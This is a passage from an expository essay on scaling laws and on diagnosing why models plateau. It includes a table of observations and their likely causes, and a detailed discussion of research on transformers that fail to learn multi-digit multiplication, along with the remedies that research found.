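Loss avoids these problems but does not reliably predict performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that a simple linear trend closely fit the relationship between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success, using models of up to 17 billion parameters to predict task accuracy at up to 6.7 times the training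 budget of their smaller experiments. That range is useful for planning the next model but short compared with the extrapolations needed to find a ceiling.

### From observation to likely cause

| Observation | Likely cause | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new recipe passes the limit with the same architecture | Training | The recipe added data or extra steps at answer time |
| Distilled or hand-set weights beat ordinary training | Training | None, but the weights may be too fragile to be useful |
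| Failure begins at the size a theorem predicts and moves with depth | The architecture, in one pass | The training examples changed size along with the depth |
| A rival's compute multiplier stays constant | A worse coefficient | The range of budgets is too narrow |
| A rival's compute multiplier grows faster and faster | A higher floor | Poor settings for the largest transformers |
| Loss falls on the training text but not on new text | Too little fresh data | Too little regularization, such as weight decay |
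| Every design levels off at the same score | Wrong answers in the benchmark, or entropy | The designs share a weakness |
| Accuracy stays at chance while the loss falls | The way of scoring | The improvement is in unrelated abilities |
| A large run ends above its published forecast | Unclear | A ceiling, a break in the curve or unstable training |

### A plateau in multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a plateau that could easily be mistaken for a ceiling. They trained a two-layer transformer on about 80,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The model had to write the answer without intermediate steps, starting with the last digit. It quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, and later the third from the end, but never the four in between. Fewer than 1% of its answers were completely right. Training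 for 60 passes over the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better.

A shortage of data can't explain the poor results, because the model did just as badly on its training examples. The scoring can't fully explain them either. Counting only perfect answers makes the model look worse than it was, since it got about 81% of individual digits right, but its loss on the middle digits had also stopped falling.

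Bai and colleagues then showed that the limit came from training. They began with training examples that included the written working and deleted a little more of it with each pass over the data, until only the question and the answer were left. The same two-layer architecture then got every test answer right without writing any working. In another experiment, the model never saw the working, but it got 99% right after being trained to predict the running total behind each digit as well as the answer.

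The successful model also learned connections that ordinary training had missed. A middle digit of the answer depends on many products of digit pairs, plus the carry from the digits before it. The model's first layer computed these products and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck at a local optimum that lacks these connections. They infer this from the loss curves and didn't test whether the loss rises in every direction, so the ordinarily trained model may instead have been in a very flat region.

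They also say that scaling doesn't help, which is too strong, because they cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their results also don't show how a two-layer transformer would do with much longer numbers.

A later paper, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), argues that researchers had made the problem hard by writing the numbers as a single line of text, which puts related digits far apart. It arranges the products of the digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step needs only neighbouring cells, and finds that a network with 321 parameters is enough. No design can be more accurate than a transformer that gets every answer right, but another design can match it with far fewer parameters, at least for multiplication.
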